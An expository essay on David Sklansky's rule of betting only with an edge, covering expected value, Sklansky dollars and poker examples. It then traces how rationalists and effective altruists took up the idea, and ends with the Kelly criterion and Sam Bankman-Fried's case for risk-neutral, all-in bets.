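# Sklansky's "Getting the Best of It" and the rule of betting only with an edge

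## Sklansky's book and what it means to have the best of it

*Getting the Best of It*, by the American professional gambler and poker theorist David Sklansky (1947–2026), covers the mathematics and practice of gambling. The title is gamblers' slang. In any bet, the side that makes money on average has "the best of it", and the other side has "the worst of it". Sklansky built the book around one rule, that a gambler should bet only when the odds, weighed against the payoff, are favourable.

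Sklansky came to gambling from insurance mathematics. He dropped out of the University of Pennsylvania, had passed several of the Society of Actuaries' professional exams by age 20, and worked for an actuarial firm, where the job is to estimate what a risk costs on average and price it accordingly. According to the obituary in Card Player, a poker magazine, he then moved to Las Vegas and did well at poker, blackjack card counting and sports betting. He won three World Series of Poker titles, two in 1982 and one in 1983. He died of heart failure in Las Vegas on 23 March 2026, aged 78.

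Poker takes up only one of the six parts of Sklansky's *Getting the Best of It*. The others cover the mathematics of gambling, general gambling concepts, sports and horse betting, blackjack, and other casino games. Sklansky added fourteen chapters when he revised it, and the expanded book's topics include Bayes' theorem (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), hedging, the "law of averages" and the mistakes casinos make. Rolf Slotboom, in *Poker Authors Analyzed*, a series of columns on poker writers, called the book "very analytical" and its essay "The Eight Mistakes in Poker" a classic. Two Plus Two Publishing, a gambling press in Nevada, issued Sklansky's *Getting the Best of It* (1989) as a second edition. The current revision is Sklansky's *Getting the Best of it!* (2023).

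Sklansky set out the same reasoning for poker in *The Theory of Poker*, an expanded and retitled version of his *Sklansky on Poker Theory* (1978). His poker examples discussed here come from that book and from columns and interviews, not from *Getting the Best of It*.

### Expected value, edge and variance

Whether a bet is a good one depends on its expected value (EV), which is its average result. To find it, multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. For a bet with one way to win and one way to lose:

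EV = (chance of winning × amount won) − (chance of losing × amount lost)

The edge is the expected value as a share of the stake.

The University of Hong Kong's *Expected values* uses a $1 bet on a single number at roulette as its casino example. The wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and a winning number pays $35. The expected value is (1/37 × $35) − (36/37 × $1), or minus 2.7 cents, which gives the player an edge of −2.7% and the house an edge of 2.7%. The house's edge comes entirely from the zero, because with 36 pockets and the same payout, the bet would break even on average.

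OpenStax's textbook chapter *Expected Value* describes a favourable bet in which a player rolls a die, winning $10 on a six and losing $1 on anything else. The expected value is (1/6 × $10) − (5/6 × $1), or about 83 cents a roll. The player loses five times out of six but still has the best of it. If the prize drops to $3, the chance of winning stays the same but the expected value falls to minus 33 cents. The bet breaks even at a prize of $5. SuperSummary's study guide *The Theory of Poker* recounts a simpler example from Sklansky. A coin flip at even money has an expected value of zero for both sides, while the side getting 2 to 1 on the same flip earns an average of 50 cents for every dollar bet.

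Intuition is a poor guide in games only slightly more complicated than these. In chuck-a-luck, the player bets $1 on a number, the house rolls three dice, and the player wins $1 for each die that shows the number. On average the player loses almost 8 cents per dollar bet, nearly three times as much as in roulette. Of the 216 ways the dice can fall, 125 do not show the number, 75 show it once, 15 twice and one three times, so the expected value is (75 + 30 + 3 − 125)/216 dollars. The University of Pittsburgh's course *HPS 0628 Paradox* uses the game to show how computing the expectation refutes the natural guess that the player is the favourite. The guess is natural because three dice, each with one chance in six of showing the number, seem to give an even chance of winning, with a bonus for doubles and triples.

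A bettor gets the best of it when somebody else has set the odds too high. The University of Hong Kong points out that racetrack odds reflect how much money the public has staked on each horse, which need not match the horse's real chance of winning. At 8 to 1, a winning $1 bet returns $9, so the bet is good if the horse wins more than one time in nine. A bettor who judges horses better than the crowd can look for such bets. A card counter in blackjack gets an edge differently, by tracking the cards already dealt and raising the stakes when the remaining ones favour the player.

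Variance, the scatter of actual results around the expected value, can hide a real edge for a long time. The Society of Actuaries' *The Wizard of Odds* (2000), a list of commandments for gamblers, says that even the best card counters probably have an edge of only about 1% and can lose for an entire month. Suppose, for simplicity, that every bet wins or loses exactly $1 and the player wins 50.5% of them, which is an edge of 1%. After 1,000 bets the average profit is $10, but the standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) is about $32, and more than a third of such players would be behind. After 10,000 bets both figures are about $100, and about 16% of players would still be behind. Average profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so a player with an edge eventually comes out ahead, provided he hasn't bet too much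 along the way and gone broke.

Players can also change the variance of a bet without changing its expected value. In Card Player's *There's More to Expected Value Than Dollars and Chips*, a player named Bellin holds the best possible hand with cards still to come and $1,200 in the pot. His opponent asks how many times he wants to "run it", which means dealing the remaining cards several times and awarding a share of the pot each time. Bellin's average winnings are the same however many times the dealer does this, but with more runs he is less likely to lose the whole pot to one unlucky card. A rule based only on edges therefore doesn't help him choose the number of runs.

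### Earned money and the hourly rate

If results are this noisy, a player who judges bets by how they turned out will learn the wrong lessons. Sklansky instead judged a bet by its expected value when the player made it, and counted that amount as earned whatever cards came next. SuperSummary describes a hand of no-limit hold 'em in which he held the best possible straight and called instead of raising. This tempted an opponent with two pair to call, although the pot was too small to justify calling given the opponent's chance of improving. The opponent made a full house and won. Sklansky maintained that he had played correctly, because he had got the opponent to make a bet that loses money in the long run.

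Poker players have turned this into a unit of account, "Sklansky dollars". The Poker Bank's *Sklansky Dollars* gives the formula:

Sklansky dollars = (total pot × equity) − last call

Equity here is the player's chance of winning the pot when the money goes in. In The Poker Bank's example, a player with two aces calls an opponent's last $100, and the opponent turns over an ace and a king. The aces win 87.9% of the time, so the player's share of the $200 pot is worth $175.80, and subtracting the $100 call leaves $75.80. The player loses the $100 to a bad run of cards, but the call still counts as a gain of $75.80.

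Part of the appeal is psychological. Card Player's *Am I Making a Good Bet* describes a pot of about $2,100 that its writer lost after putting in roughly $1,000 with a 73% chance of winning. He told himself that he had earned $500, and he recommends this habit as protection against "tilt", gamblers' term for playing badly out of anger or frustration.

Sklansky dollars are an imperfect measure of skill because they depend on the opponent's actual cards, which the player could not see. Somebody who puts in $100 with two kings against two aces has about an 18% chance of winning and records a loss of about $64, even if calling was right against all the hands the opponent might have held. Sklansky dollars also don't remove the luck of being dealt aces when someone else has a hand worth betting. Over many hands, the gap per hand between real winnings and Sklansky dollars shrinks towards zero, but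 the total gap tends to grow with the square root of the number of hands, as it does for the card counter. The Poker Bank therefore goes too far in writing that the two will be equal over a long enough period.

A player who counts expected value as income can also calculate an hourly rate. David Spanier, writing about *The Theory of Poker* in The Independent, explained the calculation with draw lowball, a form of poker in which the lowest hand wins. Three weak players keep calling a £10 opening bet and then drawing two cards, a very bad play that costs each of them about £2 on average each time. If they each do it eight times an hour, together they lose 3 × £2 × 8 = £48. Four better players of roughly equal skill share that money, so each makes about £12 an hour. Sklansky told players who think this way that "what you are doing is earning", and that a good day or a bad day should no longer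 matter much to them.

The £12 comes entirely from other people's mistakes, not from outplaying the other three good players, and SuperSummary adds that the house takes its cut, the rake, out of it. If the house charged £5 an hour for each seat, £7 would be left. If the three weak players went home, the four who remained would have no edge over one another, and each would lose £5 an hour to the house even while playing as well as before. So choosing a table matters as much as playing the cards well, and Sklansky ends the book by teaching readers to size up a game before they sit down. How often a mistake comes up matters too. In a 2024 Card Player interview, *Theory Of Poker Author David Sklansky On Being a GTO Deviant*, he complained that even the best players confuse clear-cut errors with important ones, when an indisputable error can cost very little because the situation hardly ever comes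 up.

### The rule at the poker table

The rule of betting only with an edge needs some revision for poker. A casino game offers a choice between betting and walking away, but a poker player can usually play the same hand in several ways.

Spanier takes an example from Sklansky in which a player holds a full house in five-card draw and can expect to win. Someone ahead has bet. If the player raises, the first bettor will call the raise but the two players still to act will fold, so the raise brings in one extra unit. If the player only calls, the two behind will probably call as well, which brings in two. Raising has a positive expectation but is the wrong play, because it gives up a unit. Both plays have an edge, so the rule "bet only with an edge" can't decide between them. Sklansky recommends the play with the highest expected value, and the rule about edges is the special case where the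 only alternative is to do nothing. The answer also depends on reading the opponents correctly. If each of the two players behind calls with probability q, calling gains 2q units on average, so it beats raising only when q is above one half.

Players can also misjudge their edge by counting money they have already put in the pot as a loss. In Card Player's *Business Is a Poker Game*, a co-author of Sklansky's describes how he counts all the chips in the pot, ignores who put them there, and decides on the current expected value alone. Suppose a player has put $30 into a pot that now holds $120, must pay $20 to stay in, and has a 20% chance of winning. The call is worth (0.2 × $120) − (0.8 × $20), or plus $8. Measured from the start of the hand, a player who calls loses $22 on average, which looks like having the worst of it, but folding loses the full $30. The edge has to be measured from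 the moment of decision, so the call is a good bet even though the player expects to lose money on the hand as a whole.

A poker player cannot follow the rule of betting only with an edge by waiting for certainties. In many games everyone pays an ante, a small forced stake, before the deal. A player who folds every hand but the very best loses an ante each time, and the chance to win the other players' antes makes weaker hands worth playing. Sklansky therefore advises playing more hands when antes are large and waiting for better cards when they are small.

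A bet can also win more than the pot on the table. Sklansky's term "implied odds" covers money that opponents will put in later if the player's hand improves, and his example is the last hand of the 1980 world championship. Stu Ungar called a $17,000 bet from Doyle Brunson when he needed one particular rank of card to complete a straight, and the odds against getting it were 10¾ to 1. Including the $232,500 that Brunson still had, Ungar stood to win about 14½ times his call. If Brunson was sure to put in the rest of his money once Ungar made the straight, and the straight was sure to win, the call had an expected profit of about 32 cents per dollar. Ungar hit his card and won the title, but by Sklansky's reasoning the call would have been just as good if he had missed.

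The most interesting challenge to the rule extends this idea beyond the single hand. Card Player's *How to Get Rich by Breaking Even* starts from the usual view that nobody should gamble with the worst of it, and that break-even bets only make a player's bankroll (all the money available for betting) swing for no gain. It then defends an idea of John Fox, an expert at high draw poker, who sought out large break-even gambles. They cost him nothing in the long run and gave him a reputation as a wild gambler, so opponents paid him off when he had a strong hand, and he was more likely to get into weak private games.

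The article's example is a hand of limit hold 'em with one card to come and two opponents. Fifteen of the 46 unseen cards complete the player's straight or flush. The "technically correct" play is to call, and a raise is at best break-even. If both opponents call the raise, the player adds $1 to win $2, and the raise is worth (15 × $2 − 31 × $1)/46, a loss of about 2 cents per dollar raised. Against regular opponents, the article advises raising anyway, even at a slight loss, and collecting later.

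The obvious reply is that the later gains belong in the expected value. If a raise loses 2 cents now and the reputation it creates brings in 10 cents over the following weeks, the raise is worth 8 cents and the player had the best of it all along. Sklansky reasoned similarly in the 2024 interview. He advised against always raising as the first player into a pot, since a raise may drive out weak players who would lose much more later in the hand. He also noted with approval that some good players behave at the table in ways that make their opponents play worse.

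The reply is correct, but it makes the rule harder to apply because nobody can calculate what a wild reputation will be worth next month. The present cost is uncertain too. Some of the fifteen cards might give an opponent a better hand or win the player only a share of the pot, and if three of them are useless, the loss on the raise grows from 2 cents on the dollar to 22. One extra losing call from an opponent repays the loss on 46 such raises at 2 cents, but on only four or five at 22 cents. A gambler who wants to make a bad bet can always tell himself that it will pay off later, so the argument is only as good as the evidence that particular opponents remember and respond. In Poker1's *MCU gambling tip*, Mike Caro, another poker writer, goes further and defends sometimes betting without knowing who has the edge.

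The Card Player article opens by warning players prone to tilt not to read it. Spanier once saw Sklansky on tilt, just after he had gone out of the world championship at Binion's in Las Vegas. Sklansky went straight to a $20–$40 hold 'em game in the adjoining room and lost $1,000, playing wildly to work off his anger. By Sklansky's way of counting, a player who loses $1,000 in an evening can still have earned money if his bets were good when he made them, but these were bad.

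## How rationalists and effective altruists took up the poker player's rule

Rationalists and effective altruists (EAs) now weigh many of their decisions the way Sklansky weighed a bet, by expected value. The rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong, try to reason and decide better. EAs look for ways to do the most good with their money and time. Some members of both groups learned to think in expected values by playing poker, but the idea also came from moral philosophy and economics, and poker's influence is easy to overstate.

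### Sklansky's readers and the Two Plus Two forum

The best evidence of Sklansky's own influence comes from gamblers. In one of the tributes that Card Player collected after Sklansky's death, the Las Vegas oddsmaker Roxy Roxborough wrote that Sklansky's books helped him "see oddsmaking through a different prism" and singled out *Getting the Best of It*.

In *David Sklansky, RIP*, the political scientist Matt Glassman writes that Sklansky thought as a maximiser of expected value "in all aspects of life" and shaped how Glassman himself thinks about politics as well as cards. One of Sklansky's complaints was about American football. After a touchdown, which is worth six points, a team can kick for one extra point or attempt a harder play for two. In a simple example, the kick always succeeds and the harder play works half the time. A team trailing by 14 is about to score two late touchdowns,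 and its opponent will score nothing more. If the team kicks both times, it ties and has a 50% chance of winning in overtime. If it tries for two after the first touchdown, it wins without overtime half the time, and after a miss it can try for two again and still tie. Its chance of winning is then 50% + (25% × 50%), or 62.5%. Either choice is worth one point on average, so a coach who counted points instead of wins would see no difference between them.

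Glassman describes Sklansky as more of a philosopher than a technician. He can't think of a particularly important insight Sklansky had after about 2007, by which time a lot of clever people had started to analyse poker.

Sklansky's ideas also spread through the online forums of Two Plus Two, his publisher. Glassman found arguing with him there often frustrating but rarely dull, especially in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when few others thought that way. The poker professional Mike McDonald counts the books and the forum among his biggest influences. Another professional, Scott Seiver, said in a tribute that he met his closest friends through the forum, but he also called Sklansky a "monster". Card Player reports that police arrested Sklansky for domestic battery early in 2026, and that no formal charges followed. According to *Learn Probability*, a post on a trading blog, the trading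 firm SIG once assigned Sklansky's books to its staff.

### RationalPoker.com

In 2011 four LessWrong members launched RationalPoker.com, a guide to using online poker as training against cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgement. One of the four was Zvi Mowshowitz, who had played the card game Magic: The Gathering competitively and bet on sports for a living. The group argued that among players who knew the basics, the more rational ones would win, so poker could both train rationality and measure it. Readers who joined a poker site through the guide's links would earn commissions for the Singularity Institute, a research charity associated with LessWrong.

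The developers wanted readers to study their own biases and left hand-by-hand strategy to other sites. One reader objected that winning depends on that strategy and recommended *Small Stakes Hold'em*, a book Sklansky co-wrote. Another thought a poker guide looked silly without a link to the Two Plus Two forums. These passing recommendations are among the few visible links between LessWrong and Sklansky. No prominent rationalist or EA text appears to cite *Getting the Best of It* by name.

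Other readers asked whether poker could measure anything in a reasonable time. By one estimate, a good limit hold'em player needs about 100,000 hands before the expected profit exceeds two standard deviations, roughly enough to rule out luck. At 500 hands an hour, spread over several tables, that takes 200 hours. A developer replied that 200 hours is only a month or two. But that is only enough to show that a player wins at all. To show by the same standard that training had raised the player's win rate by half would take about eight times as many hands, or some 1,600 hours, before the training and the same again after it, and the opponents would be changing during that time.

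Even if the site's users made money, it would be unclear whether the site had taught them something or had simply attracted people who were already good at poker. The developers promised to publish revenue figures once there was something interesting to report, but those figures would not have settled the question. One reader concluded that the best plan was to be the house, since the house takes a cut.

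The site went quiet in July 2011, within months of its launch.

### Poker against Figgie

In 2024 a former trader at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, argued on LessWrong that poker is a slow way to learn to reason under uncertainty. He had helped run the firm's intern training, which uses Figgie, a card game the firm invented for the purpose.

In Figgie, four players trade cards in four-minute rounds. The deck has 40 cards: one suit of twelve, two of ten and one of eight. The "goal suit" is the other suit of the same colour as the twelve-card suit, but nobody knows at the start which suit it is. At the end of the round, each card of the goal suit pays ten chips, and whoever holds the most of them takes the rest of the pot. Players have to work out the goal suit from their own cards and from what others are willing to pay.

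The trader argued mostly that Figgie gives learners more feedback than poker. A poker table that deals 30 hands an hour may reveal only two or three players' cards in that time, because most hands end when all but one player have folded. A Figgie player sees three opponents' cards after every round, or about 36 hands an hour. Correct play in hold'em also means folding roughly three hands in four, so a learner mostly watches. Posters on poker forums estimate that it takes 500 to 1,000 hours to become good, whereas he said that new Figgie players find reasonable strategies within about twenty games.

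A former poker professional replied that strategy is the easy part. He said he could teach almost anyone enough in about 24 hours to win perhaps $25 an hour in a typical American casino, but he couldn't teach them the discipline to stick to the strategy through boredom and losing streaks. He argued that poker's slow, unclear feedback trains that discipline, though he admitted that after thousands of hours of play he had seldom found a use for its lessons elsewhere. Other readers objected that Figgie teaches trading more than general reasoning, and that it needs several motivated players who are already quite skilled. The trader later came to accept poker as a teaching tool and helped design a course in which students write programs that play it.

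In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz recalls that sports betting, unlike poker, gave him a feel for the difference between a 52% chance and a 48% one. At even money, those chances give edges of 4% and −4%, so a sports bettor who confuses them will lose money steadily. In poker, the same confusion is a small mistake that a player may never notice.

All of this testimony comes from people who like games. Nobody in the exchange had compared the reasoning of people trained on poker or Figgie with that of similar people who had played neither game.

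### Poker players who give money away

Poker's contribution to effective altruism is easier to document because it was financial. Raising for Effective Giving (REG) is a nonprofit that asks poker professionals to pledge a percentage of their income to charities it considers especially effective. According to the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*, the professional players Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber founded it in 2014.

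One of REG's main criteria was how much money a charity needs to save one life. According to the public radio station WFAE (2014), REG's list included charities that hand out deworming medicine and malaria nets and left out the biggest and best-known charities. In Big Think's *To be a better philanthropist, think like a poker player*, Boeree argues that some charities are 100 times more effective than others, a gap that, if real, is far larger than any edge available in a casino.

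REG had raised over $14 million by July 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Igor Kurganov*. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a group of nonprofits. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* lists the group as no longer active as of 2025.

In REG's case, the influence ran largely from philanthropists to poker players. Philosophy supplied the method of comparing charities by expected value, and poker supplied money and people who were quick to accept the method. Boeree told WFAE that she was "completely sold" on the idea after a dinner in Switzerland with a philosopher named Mannino, who became one of her partners in launching REG. Haseeb Qureshi, another former poker professional, joined effective altruism as a donor after leaving poker for software engineering.

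### Silver's River and the older sources of the idea

The best-known attempt to group gamblers with effective altruists is *On the Edge* (2024) by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver played poker professionally from 2004 to 2007, as he recounts in an excerpt that accompanies WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024). He calls the group "the River", the poker term for the last shared card in a hand, as the Washington Free Beacon explains. The group includes casino gamblers, investment bankers, technology investors, rationalists and effective altruists. One member is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom Silver considers a poor judge of expected value.

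On Silver's account, these people all maximise expected value. The Point's *The Bookmaker* illustrates this with a calculation that Sklansky would also have used for a bet on a horse. The example is a $100 bet at 5 to 1 that Donald Trump would win the 2016 election. Silver's forecast gave Trump a 29% chance, which makes the bet worth (0.29 × $500) − (0.71 × $100), or $74. Somebody who put the chance at 2% would expect to lose $88.

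Mowshowitz writes in *Book Review* that he is convinced the River is real, and describes himself and Silver as people who learned probability for gambling and later applied it to things that matter more. He says the River's members can be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. *Actuarial Review*, a magazine for insurance mathematicians, calls poker stars risk managers rather than risk-takers and says most actuaries could explain their methods. That description fits Sklansky, who has an actuarial background.

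Silver's grouping shows that its members think alike, but they may have drawn on a common source. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat developed probability theory in the seventeenth century to answer a friend's question about a dice game. Decision theory later extended the gambler's calculation to all kinds of choices by replacing money with "utility", a measure of how much the chooser values each outcome. A philosophy student can therefore learn to maximise expected value without knowing anything about poker.

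The moral part of effective altruism's reasoning comes largely from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, told Silver that in the early days he thought of the movement as an attempt to keep the good part of utilitarianism and drop the rest. Economists supplied the habit of comparing programmes by what they achieve per dollar, as REG's main criterion does. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky says that thinking in probabilities and expected values is fairly common among both EAs and rationalists, and relates it to *Rationality: A-Z*, a collection of LessWrong's early essays. Not everyone on LessWrong accepts maximising expected value as a definition of rationality. *Is Rationality Maximization of Expected Value?*, a post prompted by a trip to Las Vegas, offers counterexamples.

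### Counting lives instead of dollars

The arithmetic stays the same when the unit changes from dollars to lives or welfare, but some of the poker player's habits, such as avoiding risk, stop making sense. In an interview with Zhang (2016), *The poker pro who wants to save the world*, Boeree argues that poker players have good reason to avoid risk, but that a donor should give everything to the charity with the highest expected impact instead of spreading the money around.

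Suppose one charity saves a life for every $5,000 and another for every $10,000. A donor with $10,000 saves two lives by giving it all to the first and 1.5 by splitting it equally. A gambler might accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller swings, because a gambler who loses the whole bankroll has to stop playing. A small donor's gift is a tiny part of what the world spends on malaria, so other donors can carry on even if it achieves nothing. Extra money also matters less to a person the more they already have, but the hundredth life saved matters as much as the first. The argument for giving everything to the best charity weakens for a donor so large that the charity runs out of good uses for the money.

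Karnofsky shows what it would take to be risk-neutral about the number of people helped. A risk-neutral donor would prefer a certainty of helping 10 people to a 1% chance of helping 900, which averages 9. The same donor would give up that certainty for a 1% chance of helping 1,100, which averages 11, despite probably helping nobody. If 1,000 donors each took the second gamble independently, they would help 11,000 people on average, compared with 10,000 for certain, but there would still be about a 46% chance that they helped fewer than 10,000. Choosing the gamble makes sense only for people who care about nothing but the average.

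Charity also lacks a natural break-even point. A casino bet either has an edge or doesn't, and a gambler without one can keep the money. Many charities do some good, so "bet only with an edge" would allow donations to nearly all of them. EAs instead follow the stricter rule that Sklansky used in poker, and choose the option with the highest expected value. A donor who gives to one charity gives up whatever good the best alternative would have done with the money.

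To compare the alternatives, the donor also needs a common unit. A poker player already has one because every chip is worth the same. Silver gives the example of a dog named Dakota that ran into the New York subway shortly before rush hour. The transit authority stopped the F train to save her. With no market odds to go by, it had to weigh a dog's life against the delay to thousands of commuters, one of whom might have been an emergency worker on the way to a hospital.

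Donors also get less feedback than gamblers on whether their estimates were right. Silver told 80,000 Hours that poker players, sports bettors and investors all get feedback that gives them a reason to be accurate, and that effective altruists, with less of their own at stake, sometimes learn less about the limits of their models. A poker player who overestimates an edge loses money, but a donor who overestimates a charity loses no more than one who was right about it, and will probably never meet the people the charity did or didn't help. This lack of feedback is one reason the charity evaluator GiveWell has been wary of taking such estimates literally.

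## Sam Bankman-Fried and the size of a favourable bet

Sklansky's rule covers which bets to take but not how much to stake. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. A bet on heads has an edge of 20% whether the gambler stakes 1% of the bankroll or all of it. Each extra dollar staked adds 20 cents to the expected value, so a gambler who cares only about expected value should bet the whole bankroll every time.

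Few people defend that answer, but Sam Bankman-Fried came close to defending it in public. 80,000 Hours interviewed him before FTX failed and introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermists give priority to the far future). He is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud.

### Staking the world at 51 to 49

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a Benthamite, or strict utilitarian, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and keep playing, double or nothing.

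Bankman-Fried first stipulated that the second Earth had to be out of reach of the first, because otherwise people might have settled it eventually anyway, and the copy would not double the value. He also asked how anyone could know that the game worked as described. He then put these doubts aside and defended playing on, though he never quite said "yes". Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, invoking the St. Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a coin game with an infinite expected value that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence", but conceded that expected values become problematic once infinite amounts of happiness are possible.

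With money in place of Earths, each all-in round multiplies expected wealth by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds, expected wealth is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times the starting amount. But a single loss leaves the player with nothing, and the chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. A player who wins all ten has 1,024 times the starting amount. After 35 rounds, expected wealth has doubled, while the chance of avoiding ruin has fallen to about 1 in 17 billion.

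Bankman-Fried understood that betting this way produces extreme results. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether the richest people in the world would eventually all be risk-neutral philanthropists. He thought the idea had some merit, and that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among "the most and maybe least successful", though the public mostly hears about the successful ones.

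### The Kelly criterion

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a different answer in 1956. He looked for the share of a bankroll to stake so that it grows fastest over many bets. His formula needs four quantities:

- f is the share of the bankroll staked on each bet.
- p is the chance of winning.
- q is the chance of losing, which is 1 − p.
- b is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins, so b = 1 at even money.

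A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series of bets the player wins a share p of them and loses a share q, so the bankroll typically grows by this factor per bet:

G = (1 + bf)^p × (1 − f)^q

The same f that maximises G also maximises its logarithm, which is easier to work with:

ln G = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

At the maximum, the slope with respect to f is zero:

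pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f)

Multiplying out gives pb − pbf = q + qbf. Since p + q = 1, this simplifies to bf = bp − q, and so:

f = (bp − q)/b

The numerator is the edge, so the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the odds. Without an edge, the formula gives zero or less, which means not betting, so Kelly's rule includes Sklansky's. For the 60% coin, f = (0.6 − 0.4)/1, or 20% of the bankroll. For a coin like Cowen's, it would be 2%, but his game allowed only a stake of 100%.

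The table shows what different stakes do on the 60% coin. The typical result is the one with exactly 60 heads in 100 flips.

| Share staked | Change in expected wealth per flip | Typical growth per flip | Typical result of $100 after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | +4% | +2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | +8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% | $3 |
| 100% | +20% | ruin | $0 |

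Somebody who stakes half the bankroll each time has the best of it on every flip but still typically loses nearly everything. Equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. If a player starts with $100, a win makes it $150 and a loss on the next flip leaves $75, a quarter less than at the start. The average bankroll keeps rising because a few players with very long runs of heads end up with enormous sums. Many gamblers stake half the Kelly share in case they have overestimated their edge, which keeps about three quarters of the growth they would get from staking the full share.

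Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly formula but rejected it for himself. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he imagined somebody with $100,000 who can take a bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000. He called that reasonable but said he would bet more like $50,000, because each extra dollar was worth about as much to him as the last.

The bet is so generous that even the larger stake has positive typical growth, though less than the Kelly stake. The larger stake also makes the bankroll swing much more. If the same bet comes up ten times, there is a 35% chance of losing all ten. Staking a tenth of the bankroll each time would then leave about $35,000, while staking half would leave $98.

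### People betting on a biased coin

Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey tested how people size a bet when they know the edge exactly. In their 2016 experiment, 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, each got $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Haghani and Dewey told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet as much of their money as they liked on heads or tails. They kept what they finished with, up to a cap of $250, which they learned about only when a bet could take them to it.

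A player who bet 20% of their bankroll on heads each time and managed 300 flips, one every six seconds, had a better than 90% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the 61 players reached it, while 28% went bust, and the average payout was $91. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip at some point, and about two thirds bet on tails at least once, even though that bet had the worst of it.

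The players who bet on tails broke Sklansky's rule, but those who went all in on heads did not. Their all-in bets are still hard to defend as risk-neutral, because the cap meant that a player with $200 could gain only $50 and might lose all $200. They didn't know where the cap was, though, and they started with $25 of somebody else's money, not their life savings. The experiment shows that people with some training in finance often size bets badly even when they know the odds, but it doesn't show what a donor with billions should do.

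### Whether a donor should bet more than Kelly

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but denied that everyone should aim for the fastest growth. He thought this point was so often missed that he restated it in a 1979 paper written, except for its last word, in words of one syllable. Over enough bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly be ahead of somebody who stakes more. But in the rare cases where the person staking more is ahead, he may be ahead by a huge amount, and how much that matters depends on what money is worth to him.

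The Kelly stake suits people for whom doubling their money is as good as halving it is bad. Somebody who values wealth W at −1/W, so that halving hurts twice as much as doubling helps, should stake only about 10% on the 60% coin. A risk-neutral person should stake everything. Samuelson's objection therefore shows that the simplest criticism of Bankman-Fried, that betting more than Kelly is a mistake in arithmetic, is wrong. It doesn't settle whether each extra dollar remains as valuable to a philanthropist as the total grows.

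Bankman-Fried argued that each extra dollar a donor gives does nearly as much good as the last, because a donor's fortune is tiny next to the trillions at stake in the world's problems. His argument works even for someone who accepts Kelly's reasoning, provided that the bankroll is all the money available to a cause. Suppose one donor has $1 million for a cause and other donors have $10 billion. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2% of the whole pool, or about $200 million, so the small donor should stake the full $1 million.

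By the same calculation, the donor should stop going all in after reaching $256 million, which takes eight wins in a row and happens about once in 218 attempts. A donor who holds half the money in the field should stake only 4% of their own money on such a coin. Bankman-Fried was the largest funder of some of his causes, so for those his position was much closer to the second donor's than to the first's.

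The value of a larger fortune depends on what it would fund. Rob Wiblin argued on 80,000 Hours that $1 billion could fund many of the things Bankman-Fried cared about in niche areas such as existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and that somebody with $10 billion would struggle to find more to fund, so risking ruin for a trillion made no sense to him. But Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he wanted to pay for vaccine stockpiles, spare vaccine capacity and early detection of pandemics, which could absorb much more money. Even so, the returns on each extra dollar would have to stay almost level through several doublings to justify all-in bets with an edge as small as 2%, and Wiblin's objection is more convincing for the causes that Bankman-Fried mainly funded.

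Risk-neutral giving also works better when donors' bets are independent. If 1,000 donors each stake $1 million at even money on separate coin flips with a 60% chance of winning, together they will almost certainly finish with between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion. If they all bet on the same flip, there is a 40% chance that they will lose everything. Bankman-Fried's bets were tied together in this way. The value of FTX, the holdings of his trading firm Alameda Research and customers' willingness to leave money on the exchange all depended on confidence in cryptocurrency, as did the charities that had built their plans around his gifts.

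Ruin can also do harm beyond the loss of the stake. If each loss in the 51% game also harms other people by an amount equal to a fraction h of the stake, the bet is worth 0.51 − 0.49 × (1 + h) per dollar staked, which is negative once h is above about 4%. The harm from unpaid staff, abandoned projects and damage to the reputation of the donor's allies could easily exceed that. Even a risk-neutral donor who counted this harm would then turn down the bet.

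Nate Silver, who spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy, thinks it is rational to maximise returns only if the risk of ruin stays very low. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024), he called Bankman-Fried "irresponsible and insane" and said he had seemed almost proud of the risk he was taking. He gave 80,000 Hours an example of Bankman-Fried's poor judgement. Months before the trial, Silver asked him whether he would accept a hypothetical plea deal of two years in prison, and Bankman-Fried said he would have to think about it. Given the 25-year sentence he later received, going to trial would have meant fewer expected years in prison than the deal only if his chance of conviction was below 8%.

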